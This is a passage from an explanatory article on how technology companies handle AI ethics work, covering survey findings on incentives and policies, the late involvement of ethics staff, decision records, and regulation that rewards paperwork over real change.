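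The association also doesn't show that policies cause testing. A careful company may adopt both, and people who do the testing are more likely to know that a policy exists. Respondents reported their own behaviour, and only about half were product managers.

Rewards seem to matter more for expensive work. Respondents with clear incentives were more likely to report audits and bias testing, but the links between incentives and privacy protection or transparency were not statistically significant. An audit needs staff and a budget, whereas an employee can keep private data out of a chatbot without anyone's permission. One interviewee said that promotions depended on shipping products, so anyone who stopped a launch also hindered a colleague's career.

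Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that teams accepted suggestions more readily while a product was still an idea. Teams often consulted them after training the model, when any change would cause a delay. Frequent reorganisations made this worse by breaking up the relationships the ethics workers relied on; one intern had three bosses in three months.

Naming a decision-maker would directly address the problem of everyone assuming that someone else has decided. Deng and colleagues recommend clear responsibility for outcomes and a route for taking concerns to more senior people. One proposal is a review board like those that approve research on human subjects, but such boards are rare in industry and often lack clear authority. There is a little more evidence for recording decisions. A manager in the study by Smith and colleagues described a system in which each approved data request gets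 a number that stays in the product's record, so that anyone with a question can look it up. This makes decisions easy to trace, but nobody has shown that it improves them.

A large company could test both ideas at once. It could end a randomly chosen half of its ethics discussions with a short form stating who will decide on each concern and by what date, then count the design changes resulting from each half six months later.

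Regulation can give ethics staff an argument managers already take seriously. According to Deng and colleagues, European practitioners often said they had learned about privacy and security through the EU's data protection law, and companies have set up internal policies merely because they expected new rules. But in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, some companies formally required fairness testing without providing people who could do it.

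Rules can even reward companies for paperwork alone. After the United States banned discrimination at work, employers set up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even when the employers' practices had not changed. To avoid repeating this, Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Under such a rule, the fall-sensor company would have to show that it had deleted the log or explain why it kept it, and proof that its team had discussed the log would not be enough.
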